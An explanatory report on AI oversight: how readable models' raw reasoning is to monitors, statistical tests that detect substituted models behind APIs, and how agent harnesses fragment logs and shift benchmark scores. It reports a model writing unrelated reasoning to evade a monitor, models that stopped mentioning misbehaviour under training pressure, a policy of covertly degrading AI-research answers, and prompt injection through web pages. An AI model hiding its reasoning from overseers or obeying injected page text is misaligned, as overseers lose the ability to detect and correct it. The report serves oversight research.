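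Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has broader doubts about reasoning text. He and his co-authors point to experiments in which models trained on false reasoning paired with correct answers learned to solve problems as well as models trained on carefully prepared reasoning. The text may therefore look like a student's working without serving the same purpose. He also told VentureBeat that most users can't make sense of the raw text, citing the 30 pages R1 wrote to solve a simple planning problem.

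His point about length is a good reason to offer summaries, but not to withhold the original trace from people with the time and tools to study it. The experiments show that a trace can be unfaithful, but it can still be useful, as it clearly was for OpenAI's monitors.

A model might also learn to write misleading reasoning on purpose. To measure this ability, OpenAI gives models instructions about the reasoning itself, such as avoiding a certain word. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such instructions in only 0.3% of cases when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. By September, some models succeeded far more often. With reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

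In one example, OpenAI asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it not to reason about the question. Astra wrote about sunlight, a wooden desk and a ceramic mug in its reasoning, then answered correctly. The reasoning didn't show how it reached the answer. The question was easy and factual, though, and OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can hide its reasoning on tasks that require it to think in writing.

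### Who could check OpenAI's statement about Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) stated that Astra was less monitorable than Sol. This is fairly safe to believe, since a company has little to gain from inventing a fault in its flagship model. OpenAI also offered two reassurances that need more checking: that the evasion findings came largely from tests that called for evasion, and that Astra was better aligned overall.

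A customer can check very little of this. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning that leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. The API reports the number of reasoning tokens, so a customer with access to both models could give them the same tasks and see whether Astra writes less, but not what it leaves out. OpenAI also found that Astra can do far more than earlier models when it isn't allowed to reason in writing, but customers can't repeat that test because the commercial API rejects requests to turn reasoning off.

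OpenAI's card includes an external evaluation of monitorability by AISI, and OpenAI cites AISI's work as suggesting that the length of task Astra can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. Apollo had three days with Astra and could read its reasoning on two of them. Apollo had no access to Sol's reasoning and had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5, so it could not directly test whether monitorability had fallen between Sol and Astra. To check a claim about a trend, an evaluator needs the same access to the previous model as to the new one.

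Outsiders also can't easily check why Astra has greater control over its reasoning. The press reported that it used looped Transformers, networks that pass a text through the same layers several times and so can do more computation before writing anything. According to Infobae, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the original report "confused" but gave no details. In its card, OpenAI says it is quite confident that architecture did not cause the greater control. To test that, an outsider would probably need models with and without the architectural change, and the training records of both.

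In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that better text prediction and some architecture changes help models reason without writing. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase models' control over what they write. OpenAI expects monitoring through reasoning to get harder as models become more capable. It has promised not to let monitoring degrade beyond a limit without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but the September card did not state the limit, so an outsider couldn't tell whether OpenAI had kept that promise.

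Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Such a standard would help only if somebody outside the companies could read enough raw reasoning to apply it.

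### Do the reasons for hiding it hold up?

Developers' strongest reason for hiding raw reasoning is to prevent distillation. A model's reasoning is valuable training data for a rival, and OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models to create R1. To prevent this, OpenAI even discards saved reasoning when a customer switches to a different model family mid-conversation. Distillation is a good reason not to give raw reasoning to every paying customer. But an auditor who reads a few hundred transcripts on the developer's own computers poses a much smaller risk, and a contract can forbid training on those transcripts.

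Raw reasoning may also contain harmful material. A model may work through the details of a dangerous request before it refuses, and developers don't clean up this text the way they do answers. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning with only the flagged passages encrypted. That approach depends on how well the filter works, and mistakes matter more with a stronger model, but it shows that a developer can hide the dangerous parts without hiding all the reasoning.

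One argument for hiding a model's reasoning from customers is that if they could read it, the company would be under pressure to train the model to write nicer thoughts, and might teach it to hide its problems. This is plausible, since OpenAI has seen models stop mentioning misbehaviour after losing reward for revealing it. But hiding the reasoning isn't enough to keep a model easy to monitor. OpenAI hid Astra's reasoning from customers and is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on that reasoning in training, yet Astra became harder to monitor.

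Showing the reasoning text to users doesn't seem to determine how well a model can control it, either. In the March study that The Decoder describes, R1 had the least control over its reasoning, at 0.1%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the most, at 36.1%, although both companies had published those models' reasoning. This is weak evidence, since the two models differ in many other ways, but it should make developers less certain that secrecy protects the text. In any case, giving auditors confidential access would create much less commercial pressure than showing the text publicly.

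Convenience is a weaker reason for withholding the full reasoning. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, called the change to Gemini "purely cosmetic" and said that very few people read the reasoning in the app, though he could imagine raw reasoning becoming a critical requirement as systems grow more complex. Anthropic notes that leaving out the summary makes the answer start sooner. These are sensible reasons for a default setting, but they don't explain why customers can't switch on the full text.

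### Partial remedies

Giving auditors the raw text is the most direct remedy, and AISI and Apollo's work on Astra shows that it's practical. But as with other access for evaluators, the developer decides who gets it and for how long. Asimov Addendum proposes a wider range of access, with full reasoning for businesses that use models in critical work, enough data for safety researchers to test their methods, and records that regulators can audit. Businesses are the hardest to include, because some compete with the developer or could pass the text on.

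A sealed log would help with particular cases. The customer would keep the encrypted reasoning, and the developer would decrypt it if a court, a regulator or a contract gave sufficient cause. Customers who save the encrypted blocks already have much of what this needs, even under zero data retention. Anthropic uses its blocks to verify that Claude wrote the reasoning, and Green found that the API rejected any block he had altered, so a customer would struggle to forge one. But the developer would have to keep its old keys, and an independent person would have to watch the decryption, because nobody outside the developer could otherwise tell whether it had produced the right text. Storing the blocks for longer would also keep any personal data in them for longer.

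Publishing accuracy tests for summaries would take the least effort of any remedy and would help every customer at once. The developer would collect sessions in which the raw reasoning contains something important, such as doubt about an answer or a plan to skip a check, and count how often the summary omits it. With 400 such sessions and an omission rate of 10%, the standard error would be 1.5 percentage points. If only one session in 1,000 contains such a statement, a random sample would need about 400,000 sessions to include 400 of them. The developer's existing monitors could find candidates much faster, but the test would then miss whatever the monitors miss.

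An outside evaluator should check a sample, and the developer should also report how often summaries contain things that the reasoning did not. None of the developers' reasons for secrecy applies to these rates, so developers that sell summaries should start by publishing the rates. Even if the omission rate is low, a customer can't know whether the summary of a disputed session is accurate unless someone compares it with the original reasoning.

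## Checking which model is being served

Customers who can't read a model's reasoning may still want to rely on what evaluators learned about the model. Those findings apply only if the model answering them is the one the evaluators tested. Customers can't confirm this from the model's name, because a company can change the weights, filters or hidden instructions without changing the name, or send some requests to a different model.

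### What can change behind a name

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change to a deployed system that materially affects what users experience, made without public disclosure. Some model names are meant to refer to different versions over time. For example, "deepseek-chat" is an alias for whichever version DeepSeek currently serves, and it covered ten documented releases in 19 months. A dated name such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07" is supposed to stay with one snapshot, a fixed version of the model.

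| Change | What stays the same | Earlier findings to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New weights under an old name | Possibly only the name | Nearly everything about abilities, tendencies and refusals |
| Routing among several models | Each model taken alone | Any score that someone applies to every request |
| Fallback after a flagged request | Answers to unflagged requests | Abilities and refusals on the flagged topics |
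| Quantization | The training and, usually, the average scores | Rare failures, and results close to a pass mark |
| New hidden instructions | The weights, and so what the model could do at most | What the model tends to do and refuse |
| New filters | The weights | How well the system blocks harmful requests |

Quantization means storing each weight in fewer bits, which makes a model cheaper to run. Its effect on ability varies. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared models with 8-bit copies. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test, and its copy scored 77.8%. Quantizing the 8-billion version lowered its score on a mathematics test from 20.4% to 15.2%. Customers seldom learn which copy they are using. Of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI published the precision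 of each model.

A model's hidden instructions, or system prompt, can change without the developer's approval. On three occasions in 2025, Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt. Two of the changes were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update, according to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*.

Fallback, which Fable uses for flagged requests, is easier to trace because the provider usually reports it. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that suspicious requests to GPT-5.3-Codex went to the less capable GPT-5.2, and that the API logs named the model that answered. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that when Fable is used through the API with fallback turned on, later requests in a conversation may go straight to the weaker model for about an hour after one fallback. Those responses name the model but lack the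 marker that normally shows a switch, so a tester who looks only for markers will attribute the weaker model's answers to Fable. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* says that the institute's testing software records which model produced each answer.

A provider can also weaken a model's answers without changing its name. Willison (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that Fable 5's system card originally said Anthropic would "limit effectiveness", without telling the user, on requests aimed at developing frontier language models. Anyone measuring Fable's skill at AI research under that policy could have got a low score without knowing why. Anthropic apologised and dropped the secrecy in June 2026, and now lists such requests as a category of visible refusal.

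### The check as a statistical test

An auditor who suspects a substitution needs a reference copy, meaning a copy of the claimed model that the auditor trusts. Let P_ref(y|x) be the probability that the reference copy gives answer y to request x, and P_api(y|x) the same probability for the service. The null hypothesis is that the provider is honest:

P_api(y|x) = P_ref(y|x) for every request x of interest.

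The auditor collects sample answers, reduces them to one number, called the statistic, and raises an alarm if that number would be unusual for an honest provider. The false-alarm rate is the chance of an alarm when the provider is honest, and power is the chance of an alarm when it isn't. Power depends on which model is substituted, the share of requests it answers and the number of samples. A report should always give both figures, because a test that never raises an alarm has a false-alarm rate of zero but also has no power.

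To check which model was being served, Cai and colleagues switched off random sampling and looked for identical text. Across 100 requests, outputs from various hosts never fully matched those from the researchers' own copies, probably because of differences in hardware and software. Asking models their names also worked badly. They gave their family at best, and a hidden instruction to claim to be Llama fooled this check in most cases. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing style did no better than guessing at telling originals from quantized copies. A dishonest provider can also defeat public benchmark tests by recognising the questions and sending them to the real model.

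A stronger method compares the two sets of answers statistically. Let k be the number of positions at which two answers contain the same token. Writing a and a′ for answers from the API, and r and r′ for answers from the reference copy, the auditor estimates

MMD² = E[k(a,a′)] + E[k(r,r′)] − 2E[k(a,r)].

If both sets come from the same model, answers match across the sets as often as within them, and the result is close to zero. To judge whether it is close enough, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a result at least as large as the original, the test flags a difference.

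Cai and colleagues found that this test sometimes detected 8-bit copies of 70-billion-weight models when the copy answered every request. When the copy answered only a fifth of requests, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest provider.

### Ranking each answer

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, get more information from each paid request. For each of 100 ordinary user requests, they collect one answer from the API and 100 from the reference copy, which needs only computing time. Because the requests look like normal traffic, the provider can't easily single them out.

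The test uses the reference model to score each answer. At each position in the answer, the model ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens used. An answer containing only top-ranked tokens scores zero. The auditor then calculates the fraction of the 100 reference answers that scored lower than the API's answer, breaking ties at random. If 30 did, the API's answer gets r = 0.30.

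If the API serves the claimed model, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the values from many requests should spread out evenly. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from that:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²,

where n is the number of requests and r₍ᵢ₎ the i-th smallest value. With four requests, values of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 give 0.02, the lowest possible result. Four values of 0.9 give 0.97, because all four answers were more surprising than most of the reference answers.

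Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over every substitution rate from 0 to 100%. The average was 0.39 to 0.64 against 4-bit copies of three models, but only 0.05 against 8-bit copies of two of them, no better than the false-alarm rate. It was much higher, at 0.86 or above, for hidden instructions that unlocked harmful behaviour. The test was also less sensitive to harmless formatting differences than the token-matching approach, which flagged one host of a Mistral model in every trial because the host left out the space at the start of each answer. After Zhu and colleagues put the space back, token-matching flagged the host in 21% of trials.

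### Allowing for honest differences

Hosts can serve the right weights with different settings. They may change the temperature (which controls how random the sampling is), penalise repeated words or add a system prompt. The null hypothesis then has to cover a set of acceptable configurations. *API-TAIL* (2026), an October preprint from TokenRhythm Technologies, designs its test for this problem.

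1. The auditor runs each returned answer through the reference copy and measures how surprising it is. If sₜ is the surprise at token t (minus the log of its probability), Hₜ its expected value and σₜ² its variance, the answer's score is z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²). A score of 3 means three standard deviations more surprising than expected.
2. These scores depend on the temperature the auditor assumes. The auditor picks the one temperature, from 0.30 to 1.80, that brings the sum of all the scores closest to zero. This absorbs settings that shift every answer in the same direction.
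3. The auditor counts the answers that still score above 3.
4. The test raises an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold. To set it, the auditor simulates honest audits under 16 to 19 configurations, finds for each the count that 95% of audits stay within, and takes the largest.

The thresholds were 5 to 8 odd-looking answers in 200. If a provider swaps 10% of its answers, about 20 of the 200 come from the substitute model, and at a threshold of 5, six of those 20 have to look odd for the test to detect the swap.

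TokenRhythm collected 143,955 responses from hosts of two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, and from six possible substitutes. It classed 26 endpoints (addresses at which a host serves a model) as honest. The false-alarm rate was close to zero on most of these and 0.069 on the worst. The test had power of at least 0.69 against 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings, each pairing a substitute with short or long answers. Each audit took 200 requests, cost less than $0.16 in API charges and needed two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. The two earlier tests had no power against the main substitutes when their thresholds were set for the same range of honest configurations.

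All three failures involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the same size. On long answers, the test did not detect one deployment of it at 10% substitution, and even at 25% the power was only 0.07. This gap matters to an overseer because an old version left in service after an update is a likely kind of mix-up. The test also did not flag 4-bit copies when answers were short.

The study has two further weaknesses. TokenRhythm simulated dishonest providers by mixing answers from different models. It also classed endpoints as honest based mainly on the hosts' own descriptions, plus a brief check that the temperature setting worked. If one of the 26 endpoints was secretly substituting another model, its low alarm rate would mean the test missed the substitution.

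Audit results depend heavily on which configurations count as acceptable. When TokenRhythm left out repetition and presence penalties, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9%. Audits flagged a host that openly added its own system prompt 79% of the time with short answers and 99% of the time with long ones. Someone checking a bill might call those false alarms, but a safety auditor would want to know about an unexpected system prompt.

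### How much one alarm proves

Suppose an auditor tests an honest endpoint once a day for 30 days, and that the tests are independent. At a false-alarm rate of 0.069, the chance of at least one alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.069)³⁰ ≈ 0.88.

The auditor can expect about two false alarms a month. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.002, which is closer to that of a typical endpoint in the study, the chance of at least one in a month is 6%.

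A single alarm is weak evidence in any case if substitution is rare. Say that one endpoint in 100 swaps 10% of its answers, and that the test catches this with power 0.69. After one alarm, the chance that the endpoint is cheating is

0.01 × 0.69 / (0.01 × 0.69 + 0.99 × 0.069) ≈ 9%.

A second independent alarm raises it to about 50%. An auditor could instead wait for six alarms in 30 days. An endpoint serving the correct model would reach six only about 1.5% of the time, while one serving a substitute all month almost certainly would. This approach takes longer and would probably miss a substitution that lasted two days.

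*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses e-values, which let an auditor keep testing indefinitely. The auditor multiplies the e-values from successive tests. If nothing has changed, each e-value averages at most 1, and the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20.

Repeating the test reduces only errors due to chance. If an honest host uses a setting the auditor didn't allow for, the test will keep raising false alarms, so it makes sense to ask about the settings before accusing the host.

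### Closed models

These tests all need a trusted reference copy. If the developer publishes the weights, outsiders can download one, although they must still check that nobody has altered it. For a closed model, they have no such copy to compare with the developer's own service.

Resellers can still be checked against the developer's own API. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests relays, which are services that pass requests on to a model, for Claude, GPT and other models. Agents need a different check because they act mostly through tools. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that text-based tests can wrongly flag an honest agent provider, and instead compares which tools the model chooses in set situations. It detected the substitution of one checkpoint for another in all 630 pairs it tried.

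Outsiders can check the developer itself by asking the same questions repeatedly and comparing the answers over time. A well-known 2023 study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found that the behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed substantially over several months. But Chauvin and colleagues point out that the study compared openly different versions, so it showed how much a product can change between versions and did not detect a silent update.

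Chauvin and colleagues found a cheap way to check for model changes through APIs that return log-probabilities. They send the letter "x", ask for one token back, and compare the average log-probabilities over time. In tests on small open models, this could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint, compared with $146 for the token-matching test.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. Testing hourly over a combined 42.8 years of monitoring meant about 375,000 tests, so a 5% false-alarm rate would have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms. They therefore counted a change only if the test statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also passed a fixed minimum. No provider confirmed any changes. Two replied that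 they couldn't share details, and two didn't reply.

This method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. It also needs log-probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a test that needs only the returned text. It checks whether the model has changed since the auditor's first session, so it would miss a replacement made before then. An evaluator with access before release could check for an earlier replacement by recording the model's answers to a secret set of questions, then asking the same questions on the public service with the same settings and filters.

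Dated version names help customers avoid planned changes, but customers still have to trust the provider to serve the version named. Abraham and Bucknall looked at nine developers' APIs in 2026. All nine offered versioned names, but only two published a list showing which snapshot each alias pointed to. Only Anthropic named the exact snapshot it had evaluated, though some of its results came from other internal versions. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 used the name "gpt-5-thinking" without specifying the dated snapshot. None gave outsiders a way to verify that an API response came from the evaluated version. One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence.

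Contracts can also hinder these checks. Six of the nine developers had terms that either banned benchmarking or restricted competing uses so broadly that the restrictions might cover benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to provide a safe harbour for public-interest testing.

### What only the provider can supply

The simplest improvement would be a signed version record. It would list a hash of the weights (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file), the numerical precision, the versions of the system prompt and filters, and the dates of service. The provider would sign the record digitally, making it hard to alter or disown later. The idea is practical, since the hosting company Replicate already identifies each deployment by a content hash and keeps old versions available. But a signature proves only that the provider made these claims, and the machine could still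 be running something else.

Hardware attestation lets customers check which model is being served. The model runs in a secure enclave inside the processor, and the hardware signs a statement containing hashes of the code and weights it loaded. The customer compares these with the expected hashes. If the evaluators' tests also ran on attested hardware, anyone could check that the hashes from the tests match those of the served model without seeing the weights. The statement has to cover the filters, instructions and routing too, or the provider could still change those unnoticed. Customers also have to trust the hardware manufacturer instead of the provider's word.

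Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on one graphics processor running a model with 8 billion weights. The first token took 9% to 16% longer to arrive. Total output fell by 15% with one request at a time, but by less than 3% with 64 at once, which is closer to how a busy service works. The smaller loss is encouraging, although a frontier model spread over many processors may behave differently.

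Attestation can show that something changed, but only the provider can explain why and what effect it expects. Eight of the nine developers kept public release notes, yet fewer than half documented changes in the behaviour of existing versions. Abraham and Bucknall propose that a provider's obligations depend on the type of change. A large shift in capability or refusals would require a full new evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a new system prompt, filter or routing rule would require a logged notice within a fixed period. Their thresholds are only illustrative. Notices of new prompts and filters should come first, since a provider knows when it has changed one and needs no threshold to report it.

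## Wrapping the model in tools and products

A customer who has confirmed which model is answering still knows only part of what the product will do. Most people use models through other companies' products, and the software in those products changes what the model reads, what it can act on and who ends up with a record.

Suppose a clerk at a wholesaler types "Give Harlow 60 days to pay" into an office assistant. The wholesaler bought the assistant from an application builder, which built it on another company's model. A third company runs the customer database and supplies the tool that searches and edits it. The database lists both Harlow Exports, customer 4417, and Harlow Foods, customer 4471. The clerk means Harlow Exports, but the assistant changes the terms for Harlow Foods. Several steps in the harness could have caused the error.

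### From the request to the changed record

The harness first combines the builder's standing instructions, the wholesaler's settings, the conversation so far and the clerk's new message into the text that the model will read. The clerk sees only the conversation. The developer receives the full text with the request, and the builder can save it. If the builder saves only the clerk's messages and the replies, a later reader can't recover the settings that applied that afternoon.

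A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so the harness has to shorten long conversations. It can truncate them by dropping the oldest messages, or compact them by replacing old messages with a summary. If the clerk wrote at nine that all of the day's work concerned the exporter, and the harness had dropped that message by three, the saved conversation would still contain it. Anyone who read it later would think the model had disregarded an instruction that was no longer in its context window. Only a copy of the exact text the harness sent to the model would show what happened. After compaction, the reader also needs the original summary, because summarizing the conversation again may produce a different one.

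Along with the text, the harness sends a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and the inputs the tool accepts, such as a customer number and a number of days. The model chooses tools by these descriptions, so a vague one can cause a mistake. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) found that 20 of 30 prominent agents supported the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools. The company that supplies a tool may later rewrite its description. Unless the builder also saved the list, a log of the assistant's calls won't contain the old wording or the tools the assistant could have used but didn't.

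The harness may pass part of the job to a helper agent, a separate session with its own instructions. Here the helper searches for "Harlow", finds both companies and returns only the number 4471. The builder can log both sessions but needs an identifier to link them. If the builder saves only the main session, a later reader will see the customer number but not that the helper found two companies.

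When a tool responds, the harness turns the response into text for the model and may cut it to save space. The database company's log could show that a search returned 40 matches when the model received only the first ten. A harness can also shorten the records it sends out. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness*, the non-profit's guide to its test software, explains that the software trims long outputs and reasoning to fit within 16 kilobytes before sending them to ARC Prize. The full responses stay on the tester's computer. The trimming is sensible, but people who have only ARC Prize's copy can't recover what was cut.

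The harness may pause for a person's approval before an important change. The clerk sees "Change Harlow's payment terms to 60 days?" and clicks yes, and the builder's log records the approval with a name and a time. But the question didn't include the customer number, so the clerk unknowingly approved a change for the exporter. If the builder didn't save the question's wording, an investigator may well blame the clerk.

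Finally, the harness checks the model's request, adds the login details and sends it to the database company, whose server makes the change. Both companies can log this. If all of the wholesaler's staff work through one shared account, the database company's log lists the assistant as the source of every change and doesn't identify the clerk. A harness may also retry a request that seemed to fail, and a log of only the last attempt won't show whether an earlier one also went through. If the database keeps no history of overwritten values, it won't show what terms Harlow Foods had before.

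### Who could explain the mistake

Each party has a different part of the record, and its settings and contracts determine what it keeps. Under zero data retention, the developer may have almost nothing.

| Party | What it can hold | What it can't tell from that alone |
|---|---|---|
| User (the clerk) | The conversation, and a memory of the approval question | Which customer number the assistant used |
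| Employer (the wholesaler) | Its settings, its staff accounts and the customer's current terms | What the model read before it chose |
| Application builder | The assembled text, tool calls, results and approvals | Which Harlow the clerk meant, and the model's full reasoning |
| Model developer | The requests, the replies and the raw chain of thought | What the clerk saw on the screen, and what the database did |
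| Tool provider (the database company) | The search, the change, the account and the time | What the clerk asked for |

None of them alone can explain why a request about one customer changed another customer's record. The builder comes closest, because everything passes through its harness. With good logs, it can find the step where 4471 first appeared. It still needs the clerk to confirm which company the request was about, and the database company to confirm that its server changed the record named in the call. If the model was given both candidates and picked the wrong one, the best evidence of why may be reasoning that only the developer can read.

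Dividing a record among several companies can do more damage than shortening it. Let A be the customer that the clerk meant, W the customer whose record changed, and X whether the two differ. Say that 1% of changes go to the wrong customer, that requests are spread evenly over all customers, and that mistakes are too. Then

I(X;A) = 0, I(X;W) = 0, but I(X;A,W) = H(X) ≈ 0.08 bits.

Neither list alone contains any information about which changes were mistakes, but the two together identify every one. The database company therefore couldn't find an error by studying only its own log. Real mistakes are less evenly spread, since they are more common among similar names, so one log may offer a few clues. The lists would be easy to match if every company copied the same request number into its log. This would take almost no storage, but it would also make it easier to track what each employee does.

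### The same model in two harnesses

The harness affects what a system can do as well as what people can find out about it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends partly on how many actions the player needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

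The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model writes its own notes, and the harness carries them forward. The Provider Adapter uses features that each developer designed for its own models. For Astra, it preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next and used compaction in long games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
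|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. At equal settings, the gap is smallest at maximum effort and largest at low effort. Even with reasoning set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher in the Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness (TNW, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*). ARC Prize's policy is to score a single run rather than an average, so the small differences within the Adapter column mean little. The Adapter runs also cost less at every setting, at $17,000 to $24,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard runs.

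OpenAI had investigated the same problem in July with the earlier Sol model, which scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still read its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

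OpenAI then ran the public games with retained reasoning and compaction. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. These totals don't show how much each setting contributed. OpenAI stood to benefit from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later supported OpenAI's main point.

News reports often left out the name of the harness. TNW admits that its launch coverage set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, with both models on that harness. The improvement is still very large, but readers of the original comparison would have credited the model with a gain that came partly from the software around it.

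A test of the bare model therefore doesn't show what it can do with memory, tools and a suitable harness. Evaluators can't apply a standard correction either. Changing the harness nearly tripled Sol's score but multiplied Astra's by only about 1.6 at maximum effort, though the two comparisons used different sets of games. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it run code in a sandbox. For one maze game, Astra wrote a program to find routes, added others to handle combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. A test without a code tool could not have revealed this kind of toolmaking. ARC Prize saw no attempt to break out of the sandbox.

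OpenAI recommends relying on tests that use the settings in its own products, while ARC Prize reports results from both harnesses and uses the Standard one to compare companies on equal terms. For a dangerous capability, the result from the stronger harness should count for more, since a determined user can build one too.

The stronger setup was also harder to inspect. ARC Prize publishes replays that show each move in the games, but it couldn't see the reasoning that the Adapter preserved. In the Standard harness, it could see the notes that Astra carried forward. ARC Prize also requires developers to agree not to retain data from its unpublished games. This helps keep the games out of training data, but it may leave nobody with a readable copy of the preserved reasoning.

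### What companies publish about their agents

If safety depends on the whole system, a buyer would want test results for all of it. Staufer and colleagues looked for such results in information about 30 agents that was public by 31 December 2025. They recorded 45 items for each agent, eight of them about safety, and found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. Information was missing for 66% of the safety entries for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products.

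Only four of the 30 agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (A case study in the same paper lists only two, omitting Codex and Claude Code.) Staufer and colleagues found no information about third-party testing for 23 agents. Nearly all the agents relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a buyer could often read a card for the underlying model. But as the ARC-AGI-3 scores show, a model can score very differently in different harnesses.

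Ten agents offered detailed action traces with visible reasoning, and another six showed summarized reasoning without detailed traces of tool use. The visible reasoning may still be a summary, as it is in the Index's entry for Claude Code. Twelve agents had no usage monitoring, or only notified users who had reached a rate limit. This may be less worrying than it sounds, because a product with no usage monitoring to report could still log every action, and some of what the Index records as usage monitoring has little to do with safety. For Claude Code, the entry records that users can see how much of the context window they have filled.

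Twenty agents had a documented way to be paused or stopped, but four, including HubSpot Breeze and IBM watsonx, had none even though they could act on their own. On some business platforms, users can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. A wholesaler that noticed one assistant editing the wrong records might then have to shut down the others too, and a manager could hesitate to do that over one complaint.

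Missing public information doesn't prove that a company lacks a practice. Staufer and colleagues marked entries "none found" when they found no information and "none" only when they could confirm that something didn't exist. They read sources in English and Mandarin and did not test how the agents behaved. They also gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but got substantive comments on only four of the 30. Some of the others may run careful tests and keep the results private. A buyer who relies on public documents can't tell these companies from ones that run no tests, so it makes sense to ask for the results before signing. The entries describe the products as of the end of 2025, and some may have changed since then.

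### ChatGPT Agent, Comet and HubSpot Breeze

Staufer and colleagues compare three products in more detail. They rate independence on a scale from L1, where the user directs the work, to L5, where the user only watches.

| | ChatGPT Agent | Perplexity Comet | HubSpot Breeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | A chat product that can also use websites | A browser with a built-in agent | A platform on which businesses set up their own agents |
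| Independence | L2 to L4 | L4 to L5 | L1 to L3 during design, L5 when events trigger it |
| Approval | Needed for sensitive steps such as checkout | Proceeds by itself once started | On by default, but automatically triggered agents can run without it |
| Containment | A hosted virtual computer with limited network access for its terminal | None documented beyond defences against hidden commands | Acts mainly on the business's own databases and tools |
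| Published safety testing | Its own system card | None found for the agent | A security test by an outside firm, without methods or results |

OpenAI makes both the model and the harness for ChatGPT Agent and can see how people use it, so it could hold most of the record of a mistake like the one at the wholesaler. That makes investigation easier but leaves outsiders depending on one company's account. Users may also not expect a request to lead to an action, because the same chat window handles both harmless questions and real transactions.

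Comet works on websites whose owners may have no relationship with Perplexity. In 2025, security researchers found that text on a malicious page could act as a command to the agent, an attack called prompt injection. This risk comes from putting the model in a browser, since the bare model had no web pages to read. Website owners may also struggle to tell an agent from a person. Amazon threatened legal action over Comet's failure to identify itself as an agent. Six of the 30 agents used browser signatures and network addresses that resemble those of ordinary visitors. Of the 30, only ChatGPT Agent digitally signed its web requests, which lets a site check them against a public key. A shop that saves those signatures has good evidence of which orders came through ChatGPT Agent, but not of what the customer had asked for.

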